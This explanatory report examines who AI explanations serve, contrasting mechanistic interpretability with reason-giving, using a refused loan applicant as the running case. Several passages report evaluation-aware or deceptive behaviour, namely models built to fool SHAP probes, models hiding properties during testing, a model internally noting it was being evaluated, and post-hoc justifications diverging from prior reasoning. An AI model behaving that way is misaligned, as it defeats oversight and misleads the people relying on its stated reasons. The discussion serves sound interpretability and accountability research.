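# Who an AI Explanation Is For, and Whether Mechanistic Detail Serves Them

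## Who asks for an explanation and what each of them needs to know

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to explain to people why an AI system produced a particular output, or how the system works in general. People need these explanations because engineers do not write the rules of a modern machine-learning model by hand. A training process sets thousands or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can simply read the model's rules off those numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a younger part of the field, study how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs and test their explanations by intervening on those parts.

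Suppose a bank rejects a loan application after a model gives it a low score. The bank bought the model from a software company, and the employee who sends the rejection letter sees only the score and a recommendation. The software company, as the developer, would ask which part of the model or its training data produced the low score, so that it could repair the model. The supervisor, a public authority such as a central bank that checks how firms run their models, would ask whether the bank understands and controls the model across all its lending, and would then permit or forbid its use. The applicant would ask why the bank said no and what would have changed the outcome, in order to contest the decision or reapply with better prospects. If the case went to court, the court would ask whose act or omission caused the loss and whether that party had breached a duty, in order to assign liability.

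The bank's own staff are a fifth audience. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model to make or support decisions. Its loan officers must decide whether to follow the score in each case, but they may know little more about the model than the applicant does. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, cites a British survey of financial firms in which half the respondents reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

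### "Interpretable to whom?"

The practice of sorting explanations by audience owes much to *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), which argues that nobody should ask whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom. The paper credits others with this idea and develops it into a model with six roles: creators, who build the system; operators, who enter data and read the outputs; executors, who make the decision; decision-subjects, who are affected by it; data-subjects, whose records trained the system; and examiners, who audit or investigate the system.

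One of their worked cases is a loan application. They class the customer-facing employee as an operator and the senior staff as executors, because the senior staff decided in advance what should follow from a given output. The employee who tells the applicant "no" therefore didn't make the decision, which matters when someone asks who is responsible. The roles also have conflicting goals. An applicant wants to know how to earn a lower risk score, but a lender may fear that an applicant who knows this will game the system. Examiners investigating an old decision need the explanation as it stood on the day, and obtaining it can take a lot of resources when the model keeps updating.

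*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reported that most explanation tools then in use served engineers debugging their own models, and that few reached the people the models affected. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), a study of industry practitioners, sorted the people involved into model builders, "breakers" and consumers.

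Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, thought such labels too coarse. A doctor and a patient can both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model but need quite different things from it. An auditor may want the same fine detail as a developer without the same training. They proposed describing what a person knows separately from what the person is trying to do, and tried the scheme on 58 papers. They also suggested that the pattern in practice arises because researchers often design a method with no particular user in mind, so the result is clearest to people like themselves.

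Their objection seems right, and it is safer to treat the five audiences of the loan case as five tasks, several of which may fall to one person. A survey of 250 users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 policymakers gives this some support (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*). All three groups most wanted accuracy and privacy. Builders were more likely than users to care about understanding how a system works, but their priorities changed with the task. When judging a single answer, 56% of builders put at least one governance feature, such as an independent audit, among their top three, compared with 77% when choosing between models.

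The same survey suggests that the imbalance Bhatt and colleagues saw persists. Only 28% of users thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, against 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. These figures apply only loosely to lending, because they measure perceptions of chatbots and similar tools, and the researchers recruited the policymakers largely through acquaintances. A larger gap is that a refused applicant is not a user and may never have touched the model. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, call such people indirect stakeholders and give the example of a patient whose doctor takes notes with a language model.

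The EU's AI Act already treats some of these audiences separately. One article governs what the provider of a high-risk system must tell the deployer, and another entitles a person affected by a decision to an explanation of the system's role in it and of the decision's main elements (*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, 2026).

### Kinds of explanation

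An input attribution divides a model's output among its input variables, the facts the bank feeds in, such as income or existing debt. The best-known method is SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. It starts from the model's average output, adds the variables one at a time, records how far each one moves the output, and averages each variable's effect over every possible order.

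Suppose the average insurance premium is €500. A customer's driving record alone would raise it to €600 and the customer's car alone to €550, but the two together raise it to €850. SHAP credits the record with €200, the average of what it adds alone (€100) and what it adds on top of the car (€300). It credits the car with €150, the average of €50 and €250. The two credits add up to the full €350 increase, but a customer who sees only these figures can't tell that €200 of it comes from the combination of record and car. Customers may soon see statements of this sort. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an illustration from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors in which a premium depends 40% on driving history, 30% on vehicle type and 20% on location.

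A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs, usually the smallest one, that would have changed the outcome. For example, the bank would have approved the mortgage if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. This kind of explanation doesn't require looking inside the model, and anyone who can run the model can check it by entering the new figure. It doesn't explain why the model's cutoff is where it is.

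A language model can also write out its reasons, either before it answers or when somebody asks. An ordinary credit-scoring model produces only a number, but a bank that uses a language model to assess applications will have this text as well. It is the easiest kind of explanation to read, which is a hazard because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn, the written steps may look like human reasoning without reflecting how the model reached its conclusion.

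Mechanistic explanation goes inside. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, connects it to an older tradition in the philosophy of biology and neuroscience, where to explain something is to identify the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. In a neural network the useful parts are seldom single neurons. They are internal features, patterns of activity that researchers read as standing for a concept, and circuits, the pieces of the network that turn one set of internal features into another. (Engineers also call input variables "features", which causes endless confusion.)

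Researchers first break the model's task into smaller operations, then try to locate the component that carries out each one. Sometimes they also rebuild the mechanism from the pieces to check their understanding. This work differs from watching inputs and outputs because researchers intervene inside the model. If a circuit does the job they ascribe to it, suppressing it should change the output in the way they predict. The attribution graph, a diagram of the internal features that led from one prompt to one output, is the form of this work that comes closest to explaining a single decision.

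### One decision or the whole model

Any of these accounts may concern a single decision or the model's behaviour in general. With a simple enough model, the difference hardly matters. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of a formula that sets a house's price at 100,000, plus 50 per square metre, 10,000 per room and 30,000 per point of a postcode score (EDPS, 2025). Anyone with the formula can explain both the model and any one price. A deep neural network has no formula this simple, and a good account of one output may reveal very little about the next.

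Pérez-Cruz and colleagues assign explanations of the whole model to developers, validators and regulators, and explanations of single decisions to customers. This division is roughly right, but an applicant who is refused credit and suspects discrimination also needs to know how the model treats other people with similar finances, because one refusal cannot establish discrimination. A court may well need an explanation of the decision to find out what happened to the applicant, and an explanation of the whole model to judge whether the bank should have foreseen it.

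### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computed. Suppose the bank's letter gives low income as the reason for a refusal when the model relied on the applicant's postcode. The letter is clear and plausible but unfaithful, and an applicant who responds by earning more will be refused again. A printout of every parameter in the model would be perfectly faithful but useless to anyone at the bank's counter. Faithfulness also doesn't make a decision right, since a faithful account of the postcode's role might be the best evidence against the bank.

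The common explanation methods give limited assurance here. Among the weaknesses Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list are that an explanation may misrepresent the model's actual decision, that a small change in the input can produce a drastically different explanation, and that there is no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete. These weaknesses are a large part of why mechanistic work is appealing, since it at least examines the computation itself.

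That appeal may not extend beyond engineers. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) match explanation methods to audiences in a table. They list two mechanistic techniques, circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that extract internal features from a model's activity), as the best fit for developers only, and assign counterfactuals to operators, auditors and affected people. In the text, however, they say that auditors may also need mechanistic insight. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a study of trends in interpretability research on language models, also found that non-developers were less interested in internal components.

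*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) raises a similar legal concern, that an explanation made for developers, such as a list of aggregate weights, can be both unintelligible and unfaithful by the time it reaches an end user, and can make a right to explanation ineffective. But *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* records what has interested people so far, and the table of Dhar and colleagues is a proposal for designers. Neither tests what a refused applicant, or the applicant's lawyer, could do with a mechanistic finding that an expert had put into plain language. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for organising explanation methods, more cautiously holds that neither a transparent model nor a plausible after-the-fact account automatically gives recipients what they need.

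### "Explainability" and "interpretability"

Some official bodies use "explainability" and "interpretability" in opposite senses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute use explainability to mean why a model produced an output and interpretability to mean how it got there. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) uses the words in much the same way, adding that interpretability typically serves experts and explainability serves end users. It treats transparency separately, as the duty to give meaningful information to the people whose data an institution processes.

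NIST, the US standards institute, reverses these definitions in its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework*, where explainability answers "how" and interpretability answers "why". NIST (2021) had argued from experimental psychology that the two are distinct requirements, but many researchers use the words interchangeably. A software company that promises an "interpretable" model to banks in Frankfurt and New York could therefore be promising two different things. NIST is revising the framework, so its definitions may change.

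This report follows neither body's usage. Here, "explanation" means any account of a model or its output, whoever receives it, and "mechanistic interpretability" has the narrow meaning given at the start. Where the difference between "why" and "how" matters, the report uses those words.

The philosophers Rabiza draws on speak of "explaining why by explaining how". If they are right, a good enough account of the mechanism would answer the question of an applicant refused by a bank as well as it would an engineer's. Rabiza adds that practical considerations and the audience's interests determine how detailed the account should be, so the applicant need not be given a description of neurons. But an applicant who asks "why did you refuse me?" may also want a justification, so that they can judge whether the grounds for the refusal are fair and lawful. An account of the mechanism gives the causes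 of the refusal, but someone at the bank still has to defend the grounds for it.

### Three senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible for the refusal?" is just as ambiguous. The person asking may want to know what caused the refusal, such as a mistaken entry in the applicant's file, a flaw in the training data, the bank's choice of cut-off score, or the loan officer's failure to double-check. They may want to know who must account for the decision and correct it if it was wrong. Or they may want to know who is legally liable and has to pay.

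The three senses can point to different parties. A labelling error at the software company might have caused the refusal, the bank might owe the applicant an answer because it made the decision, and the law might make either, both or neither of them pay. Responsibility attribution means deciding which person or organisation must answer or pay, so it concerns the second and third senses. Causes are often part of the evidence for it, but somebody also has to show who had a duty to do what.

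Much of that second kind of evidence lies outside the model. Studying a network's internal features will not reveal which manager approved its purchase, for example. NIST writes that accountability presupposes transparency, and the transparency it describes ranges from design decisions and training data to who made deployment decisions, when, and how.

Mechanistic interpretability bears most directly on causes, and only on those inside the model. People disagree about whether its findings can also help decide who is accountable or must pay, or are useful only to engineers. On the mechanisms view, mechanistic detail can serve every audience if someone translates it for each. On the reasons view, people outside engineering need reasons they can assess and contest, and mechanisms are the wrong kind of explanation for them. On the records view, responsibility depends on documents, testing, and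 who knew and checked what, and courts and supervisors can assign it without anyone explaining the model.

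## The case that mechanistic detail can serve every audience

People who hold the mechanisms view want one well-tested account of what happened inside the model to be the common evidence for every explanation, including what a bank tells a loan applicant, the supervisor and the court. They argue that an explanation based only on a model's inputs and outputs can be false without anyone noticing, while researchers can check a causal account of the internals by intervening on them. They don't expect the applicant to read a circuit diagram, because someone can translate the account for each audience.

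No single work defends the whole argument in this form. Its steps come from several authors, and the more careful ones do not go as far as its conclusion.

### Why explanations from outside can fail unnoticed

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, point out that a developer can game SHAP so that it attributes a model's decisions to harmless variables when they really depend on a sensitive one, such as race. They cite a 2020 demonstration by Dylan Slack and colleagues. SHAP feeds a model many artificial combinations of inputs to work out how much each variable matters. A dishonest developer can build a model that recognises these artificial cases and uses harmless variables to judge them, so that the explanation looks normal even though the model applies a discriminatory rule to real applicants.

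Honest developers face a similar problem. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. An input attribution could have highlighted the label, but it would not have shown why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook ask what a similar weakness would mean in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

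The problem is worse if a model behaves differently during testing. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares questioning such a model to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had it, so more tests of the same kind can't tell the two apart.

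### What a tested account looks like

Kästner and Crook base much of their case on a study of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, by Chris Olah and colleagues. The team found neurons that seemed to detect curves and traced their connections back, layer by layer, to the raw image. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Simple edge detectors feed line detectors, which feed the curve detectors.

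To test whether the neurons recognised curves in general or only a handful of curved objects, the team showed them synthetic curves with different colours and fills. The neurons still responded. One researcher then built the circuit from scratch, setting the connection weights by hand according to the algorithm the team believed it had found. The handmade circuit responded to the same images in much the same way as the original.

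Kästner and Crook call this reconstruction a severe test, a term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe when a false hypothesis would very probably fail it. They think the chance to run such tests separates mechanistic work from methods like SHAP, and the curve study supports their view.

But it is one circuit in the early layers of an old image model. Kästner and Crook address the objection that large models are too complex for this treatment. They argue that nobody has to inspect GPT-3's 175 billion parameters individually, because the same patterns recur many times. They add that researchers can read every weight in a network and run any experiment they like on it, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. These are good reasons to try, but nobody has yet produced such an account of a whole model that a bank might use.

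### One finding, several readers

The curve circuit also supports the idea of translation, since its discoverers could state the algorithm behind those 50,000 parameters in "just a few English sentences". Amodei gives an even plainer example that anybody can follow. When a language model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates an internal feature for Dallas, which activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" activates one for Austin.

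Suppose a bank's language model reads the letter attached to each loan application and infers the applicant's gender from the wording, although the form never asks for it. SHAP values for the variables on the form would not include gender. An engineer finds an internal feature that represents gender, suppresses it, and the model approves an application it had refused. The developer now has a component to repair, and the supervisor has grounds to examine other refusals. The bank can tell the applicant that the model's guess about her gender decided the outcome, and a court has evidence of what caused the refusal. All of them would be relying on the same experiment. If the bank instead gave SHAP values to its supervisor and counterfactuals to its customers, the two explanations would have no such common basis and might be inconsistent.

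Kästner and Crook suggest that mechanistic research could serve the general public with less translation. Lay people often trust a technology because they believe that "someone, somewhere understands the system deeply", and mechanistic research could make that belief true. This might reassure an airport passenger, but it gives a refused applicant no grounds to contest the decision.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) makes the most ambitious legal version of this case by comparing AI systems with human officials. When government experts document a decision, it argues, the public gets "accountability for what experts say they did, not for what they actually did", because nobody can inspect an official's reasoning directly. If interpretability methods work, the essay argues, reviewers could examine how an AI system reached its result and whether its reasoning followed the statute,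 so courts could review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure. Under this proposal, the ordinary forms of accountability would continue alongside such review.

### What supporters promise to regulators and markets

Amodei argues that companies keep AI out of some high-stakes financial work because they can't set limits on its errors. He calls opacity "literally a legal blocker" in mortgage assessment, where the law requires explainable decisions. The essay names no statute, and a law that requires an explanation may not require a mechanistic one. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic hopes interpretability will give it a commercial advantage in industries that prize explanations of decisions.

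*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda by 29 authors from AI companies, universities and non-profits, gives a broader list of uses. It connects the field with liability law, the detection and reporting of incidents, checks on whether firms comply with the EU's AI Act, and explanations under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It counts auditors and end users among the people the field could serve. It also acknowledges that these uses are far off, since few of the tools had found real use and they had not beaten simpler methods that don't use a model's internals. It warns, too, that companies could misuse the promise of interpretability in lobbying. The list is best read as reasons to fund the research.

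Sengupta and colleagues come closest to a design. They call mechanistic interpretability the "technical substrate" for private governance, meaning the checks that auditors, certifiers, insurers and buyers impose on AI companies without waiting for the state. Developers would build models out of separable modules from the start and fit them with "audit hooks", which permanently log each decision and the circuits behind it. An auditor could then trace an output to its internal causes. A certifier could repeat the same interventions on every new version to check whether the circuits still behaved as before, and an insurer could examine how robust the safety-critical circuits were. Buyers could require traceability in their contracts. To protect trade secrets, each party would see only what its role required.

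Sengupta and colleagues admit that the necessary tools, training and institutions do not exist at scale, and they propose starting with trial audits of medium-sized open models. They also warn of "explanation theater", compelling stories about a model that do not hold up under scrutiny. An auditor who accepted such a story would be worse off than one with no explanation, because the audit would create false confidence.

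### Today's methods and the ones people hope for

Much of the disagreement about this view disappears once we specify when it is supposed to become true. In April 2025 Amodei bet that a reliable "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027. The company had by then found over 30 million internal features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei suspected that even a small model holds a billion or more concepts, in which case the company had found at most about 3% of them. He also thought it was too early for governments to require such scans, because it wasn't clear what companies should have to do.

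Two of the leading teams have since adopted less ambitious goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could solve directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar move at Anthropic, from seeking a complete account of how models work to safety work that produces benefits within 6 to 18 months.

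Lindsey's reasons are relevant to the translation argument, though. Anthropic's models have taken part in incidents including cyberattacks on real systems, and Lindsey sees a growing need for "forensic investigation, root-cause analysis, and legible public communication". This is the mechanisms view on a smaller scale, because the team wants to explain particular incidents to outsiders without first explaining the whole model, whereas Kästner and Crook thought the point was to explain the whole system.

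Nick Cammarata, who worked on the curve circuit and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata thinks the field misread its early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense, but 99% to 100% did after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with model size and training data unchanged. Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis. If it holds up, the 2025 estimates of how much remains hidden will need revising, but understanding single neurons still isn't enough to explain a decision.

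### What has to be true for the argument to work

The account has to be accurate, and people other than its author have to be able to confirm it. Later evidence on this is unfavourable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the principle that two auditors of the same system should reach the same conclusion. It finds that researchers identify different circuits depending on their analytic choices, even when each choice is defensible, and that standardising any one choice does not solve the problem. The paper concludes that such evidence does not yet meet the standard it would be presumed to meet if filed under the AI Act.

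Other researchers are trying to raise that standard. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) checks whether ten well-known papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist of evidence that any circuit explanation should supply. Neither would help an outsider without access to the model, because a finding that only the developer can reproduce is weak evidence in a dispute with the developer. Seth and Sankarapu observed in May 2026 that the most promising tests need a model's weights and internal activity, which the rules then in force did not give to independent assessors.

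An accurate account of one mechanism may still miss the decision that somebody is asking about. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of systems that carry out long tasks on their own, describes full mechanistic understanding of their behaviour as far beyond current capabilities. It considers narrower work on safety-critical mechanisms, such as the circuits involved in following harmful instructions, a realistic near-term aim. Kästner and Crook had earlier argued that fairly abstract descriptions are sometimes enough, and they concede that no mechanistic account will predict every effect of a model in society.

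Correct science can also be translated badly. Joshua Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that people tend to prefer explanations that make sense to them, while the field puts mechanistic correctness first. He gave the example of a player who swings and misses. The mechanistic explanation involves a low swing and muscles short of fuel because she hadn't eaten, but a spectator rarely wants to know that.

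Software may soon do much of the translating. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct that activity from the words alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes internally represented that it was being evaluated when its output didn't mention this, and the researchers confirmed such findings by other methods. The descriptions can also include a user's gender or occupation where the model could infer it from context, which is what the engineer in the loan example would be looking for.

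But the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness, and a description could in principle allow a good reconstruction while misleading anyone who reads it literally. Lindsey says that such tools already help Anthropic monitor its models, though they are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A bank would need the same independent confirmation that the researchers sought before giving such text to an applicant.

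Finally, the account has to answer the question that was asked, and the view's own supporters have narrowed their claim on this point. Sengupta and colleagues presented checking compliance with anti-discrimination rules as a leading use for circuit-level audits. In 2026 two of the three, Seth and Sankarapu, rated behavioural tests sufficient for setting bounds on bias and marked mechanistic evidence "not needed". They require mechanistic evidence only for claims that a model has no hidden objectives and does not deceive, and even there they call it "necessary but not yet sufficient".

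That seems right for the supervisor in the loan example, who could send the bank's model pairs of letters that differ only in the gender they suggest and compare the scores. The refused applicant could also learn a good deal from the same test on her own letter. But rewording a letter may change more than the writer's apparent gender. Suppressing a single feature inside the model might isolate the cause more cleanly, if that feature really represents gender.

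## The case that people outside engineering need reasons, not mechanisms

Suppose the engineer in the loan example was right about the gender feature, and the bank tells the applicant so in plain words. She can object at once, but only because she already knows, independently of anything in the network, that a lender may not count her gender against her.

Suppose the engineer had found instead that the model marks down applicants who write long sentences, and that such applicants default slightly more often. This finding is short, accurate and easy to understand. The applicant still can't tell whether the bank treated her fairly, and a clearer description of the mechanism wouldn't help.

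People who argue that non-engineers need reasons rather than mechanisms often conflate two objections. The first is that mechanisms are too complicated for lay readers, which a good plain-language explanation could fix. The second is that a mechanism shows how the model computed a decision, when the applicant or the court asked what justifies it. Explaining the mechanism in plainer language can't fix that. Some of the best-known evidence for their position supports only the first objection.

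### What people want when they ask why

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to one another. A main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People want to know why something happened rather than something else they had expected, which Miller calls the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

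When an applicant asks why a bank refused her, the facts she needs depend on the foil, meaning the alternative she is comparing the refusal with. She may want to know why the bank didn't approve her, why it approved a colleague on the same salary but not her, or why it approved her last year but not this year.

Explanations are also selective. An event can have countless causes, and people pick out one or two, influenced by their biases. Explanations are social too, because the explainer adapts the account to what the listener seems to know, and the listener may argue back. Miller adds that statistics alone seldom satisfy anyone. "People like you default more often" is a poor answer unless the bank can explain why they do.

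By these standards, an attribution graph still has to be turned into an explanation. Miller writes that showing someone a causal chain is "not (necessarily) an explanation" and doubts that lay users could interpret one for most AI models, however it is presented. The EU's highest court has since refused to accept a formula alone as an explanation.

Miller's findings are a reason not to give people raw mechanisms, but they don't rule out the mechanisms view's plan to translate them first. A contrastive question is still a question about causes, and it is often easier to answer than a question about all of them, because the answer need only mention what differs between the two cases. The engineer who suppressed the gender feature found such a difference. A translator would choose which finding to mention and put it in terms the applicant knows.

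The findings are also not fully settled. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher Ruben's doubts that causal explanations must be contrastive, though it agrees that contrastive ones are easier to produce. Miller's survey focuses on everyday explanations between people, while later experiments directly tested lay readers of AI explanations.

The stronger objection depends on a distinction that Miller draws. For Miller, a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. Miller also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who notes that "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, while ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them that way. A credit model is like the ball bearing because the bank uses it for a purpose, and the bank has to answer for that purpose and for the means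 it chose.

### Describing a rule and defending it

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) explains why an accurate description of a model may not help the applicant judge its fairness. A model is inscrutable if people can't understand its rules even when they are free to inspect them. It is nonintuitive if people understand the rules but can't see why they should make sense. The long-sentences rule is nonintuitive but not inscrutable. A good description makes a model's rules understandable, but it doesn't show why they should make sense.

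Selbst and Barocas argue that people overlook this because intuition usually fills the gap. An applicant who learns that the model relied on her low income immediately sees why a lender would care, and if she learns that it relied on her gender, she sees that it shouldn't have. They call intuition the "unacknowledged bridge" between describing a decision and evaluating it. Intuition fails when a pattern is "simply strange", neither obviously right nor obviously wrong, and machine learning is most valuable for finding such patterns.

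Selbst and Barocas reviewed American credit law, the GDPR and the technical methods of the time, and concluded that all of them stopped at describing how a model operates. Mechanistic interpretability gives a deeper description than those methods, but it is still only a description. Finding a circuit that links long sentences to default risk would prove that the model uses sentence length to predict default. Whether a lender may use that rule depends on the law and on facts outside the network, such as whether sentence length stands in for the applicant's native language. Selbst and Barocas want developers to document the choices they made in building the model, including the options they rejected, which brings their position closer to the records view.

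*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) also puts justification ahead of explanation. Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI treats explanation as a way to find out whether a decision is justified. If that is the aim, a mechanism can be useful evidence without being the justification.

### The comparison with human judges

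A judge who rules against someone gives reasons. Nobody asks for a scan of the judge's brain, although something in that brain caused the ruling.

Some scholars defend opaque AI by arguing that a human brain is as much a black box as a neural network, an argument known as universal inscrutability. They say that if we accept decisions from people whose brains we can't read, we have no special reason to reject decisions from machines.

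Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, accept for the sake of argument that brains are opaque, but say this is irrelevant because brain processes cause decisions without justifying them. The law requires justification, specifically the decision-maker's motivating reasons, which are the considerations that the person took to favour the decision and acted on, even if mistakenly. For example, a lactose-intolerant woman who refuses a cake because she wrongly thinks it contains milk has a motivating reason but not a normative reason, one that really counts in favour of refusing, and a description of her neurons would contain neither kind of reason.

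Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that people can usually state their motivating reasons, while opaque models can't. They don't think information about a system's design makes up for this. They imagine an official who denies someone a benefit and, when asked why, says only who appointed her, under what law, and how she guards against bias. This supports her authority to decide but doesn't explain her decision. They think the person concerned loses something when no reasons are available, though accuracy and speed may well outweigh that loss.

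Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, reply that defenders of universal inscrutability never wanted causal diagrams either. They agree that the law wants justifying reasons, but deny that these have to come from anyone's motives. An official's motives are hidden in "the black box of the human mind" and may have little to do with what makes the decision lawful. They say the law needs the institution's reasons, which officials reconstruct when someone asks for them. People also invent flattering explanations of their own conduct afterwards. On their account, an AI system's lack of motives doesn't matter if it can produce justifying reasons as good as a person's.

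Neither side thinks a mechanism could justify a decision, but they disagree about whether the stated reason has to be the real one. Slosser and Olsen are right that people are unreliable at reporting their own motives, and Sarid and Ben-Zvi seem too confident on this point. Language models have also changed the problem since 2023, because they readily produce reasons for any decision. But it is hard to believe that only the quality of the stated reasons matters. If that were true, a bank could justifiably refuse loans to women because they are women, as long as its software wrote well-reasoned letters citing their debts.

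In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi objects to AI judges on related grounds. Even a system that correctly predicted how a good judge would rule might rely on syntactic patterns in legal texts, which are not the kind of rationale a valid judgment needs.

### AI systems that give reasons

If people need reasons, perhaps engineers should build systems that give them. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue for this in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* by considering the person who acts on a model's advice. Their example is Herbert, a hiring manager whose software ranks applicants. Herbert puts April, a Black woman, in his top three, but the software doesn't. The software may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he decides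 will be arbitrary, and he isn't directly responsible for it in the moral sense of deserving blame.

If Herbert knew the software's reasons, he could find out where its assessment differs from his. They may differ on a fact, such as how much work experience April has, or on how a fact should count. A counterfactual explanation won't always reveal this. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and the software reports that it would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. Herbert still doesn't know whether the software counts the bribe against April or has just stopped counting Yale in her favour.

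A loan officer who disagrees with a credit score is in Herbert's position. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) lists the obligation to justify one's actions with good reasons as one of three dimensions of responsibility. The officer can hardly meet that obligation by repeating the score.

For Baum and colleagues, a piece of information is one of the system's reasons if it plays a certain role in determining the output. They don't assume that software is aware of anything. (*The Reasons of AI Systems*, by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, defends this use of "reasons" at more length.) The explanation must therefore refer to information that actually contributed to the recommendation, "and not to confabulations".

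That requirement makes a reason explanation partly a claim about the mechanism. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network may contain no reasoning process to report, or one that people can't access or understand. They suggest building a simpler model that makes nearly the same recommendations in similar cases, and taking the reasons from that. But a simpler model can match the original's outputs while relying on different information, in which case the reasons would be confabulations. Someone would have to check them against the original model, so reason-giving AI may need mechanistic interpretability more than Baum and colleagues suggest.

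### When the stated reason is a pretext

The view that people need reasons is hardest to defend when the stated reason is legitimate but isn't the real one. For example, a bank might tell a woman that it refused her application because her income was too low. Her income is low, and that is a lawful ground for refusal, but the bank's model would have approved a man with the same income.

Courts know this problem from human officials. In 2019 the US Supreme Court reviewed the Commerce Secretary's decision to add a citizenship question to the census. The Secretary said that the answers would help enforce the Voting Rights Act, but the court found that this reason didn't match the evidence of how the decision came about. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions". The judges found the mismatch from documents and testimony, without needing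 to know how anyone's brain worked.

The case for looking inside is stronger for a model than for an official. An official leaves emails and witnesses behind, and may tell the truth under cross-examination for fear of the consequences. A language model can write a plausible defence of either outcome, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter it. Sarid and Ben-Zvi point out that American courts look behind an agency's official reasons only after a strong showing of bad faith, and that an algorithm never displays bad faith. They offer this as a difference between people and machines, but it also means that the bank could pass on a model's false reason in good faith, and that reason could escape the test that caught the Secretary's.

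There is some evidence that the reasons a model gives after a decision differ from those it wrote beforehand. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave nine language models 200 moral dilemmas and compared the reasoning each model wrote before its verdict with the justification it gave afterwards. One model's reasoning was encrypted, but each of the other eight used a different main type of argument in its justification on at least 20% of the dilemmas. This doesn't prove that the justifications were pretexts, since a decision can have several good grounds. For two of the models the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning, and the written reasoning may itself misrepresent what produced the verdict. Still, a bank that relied on the justification alone would often be quoting an argument that wasn't the main one in the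 model's written reasoning.

If the bank kept a copy of the model that refused the applicant, an engineer can also repeat the suppression experiment on the model as it was that day, which no court could do with an official.

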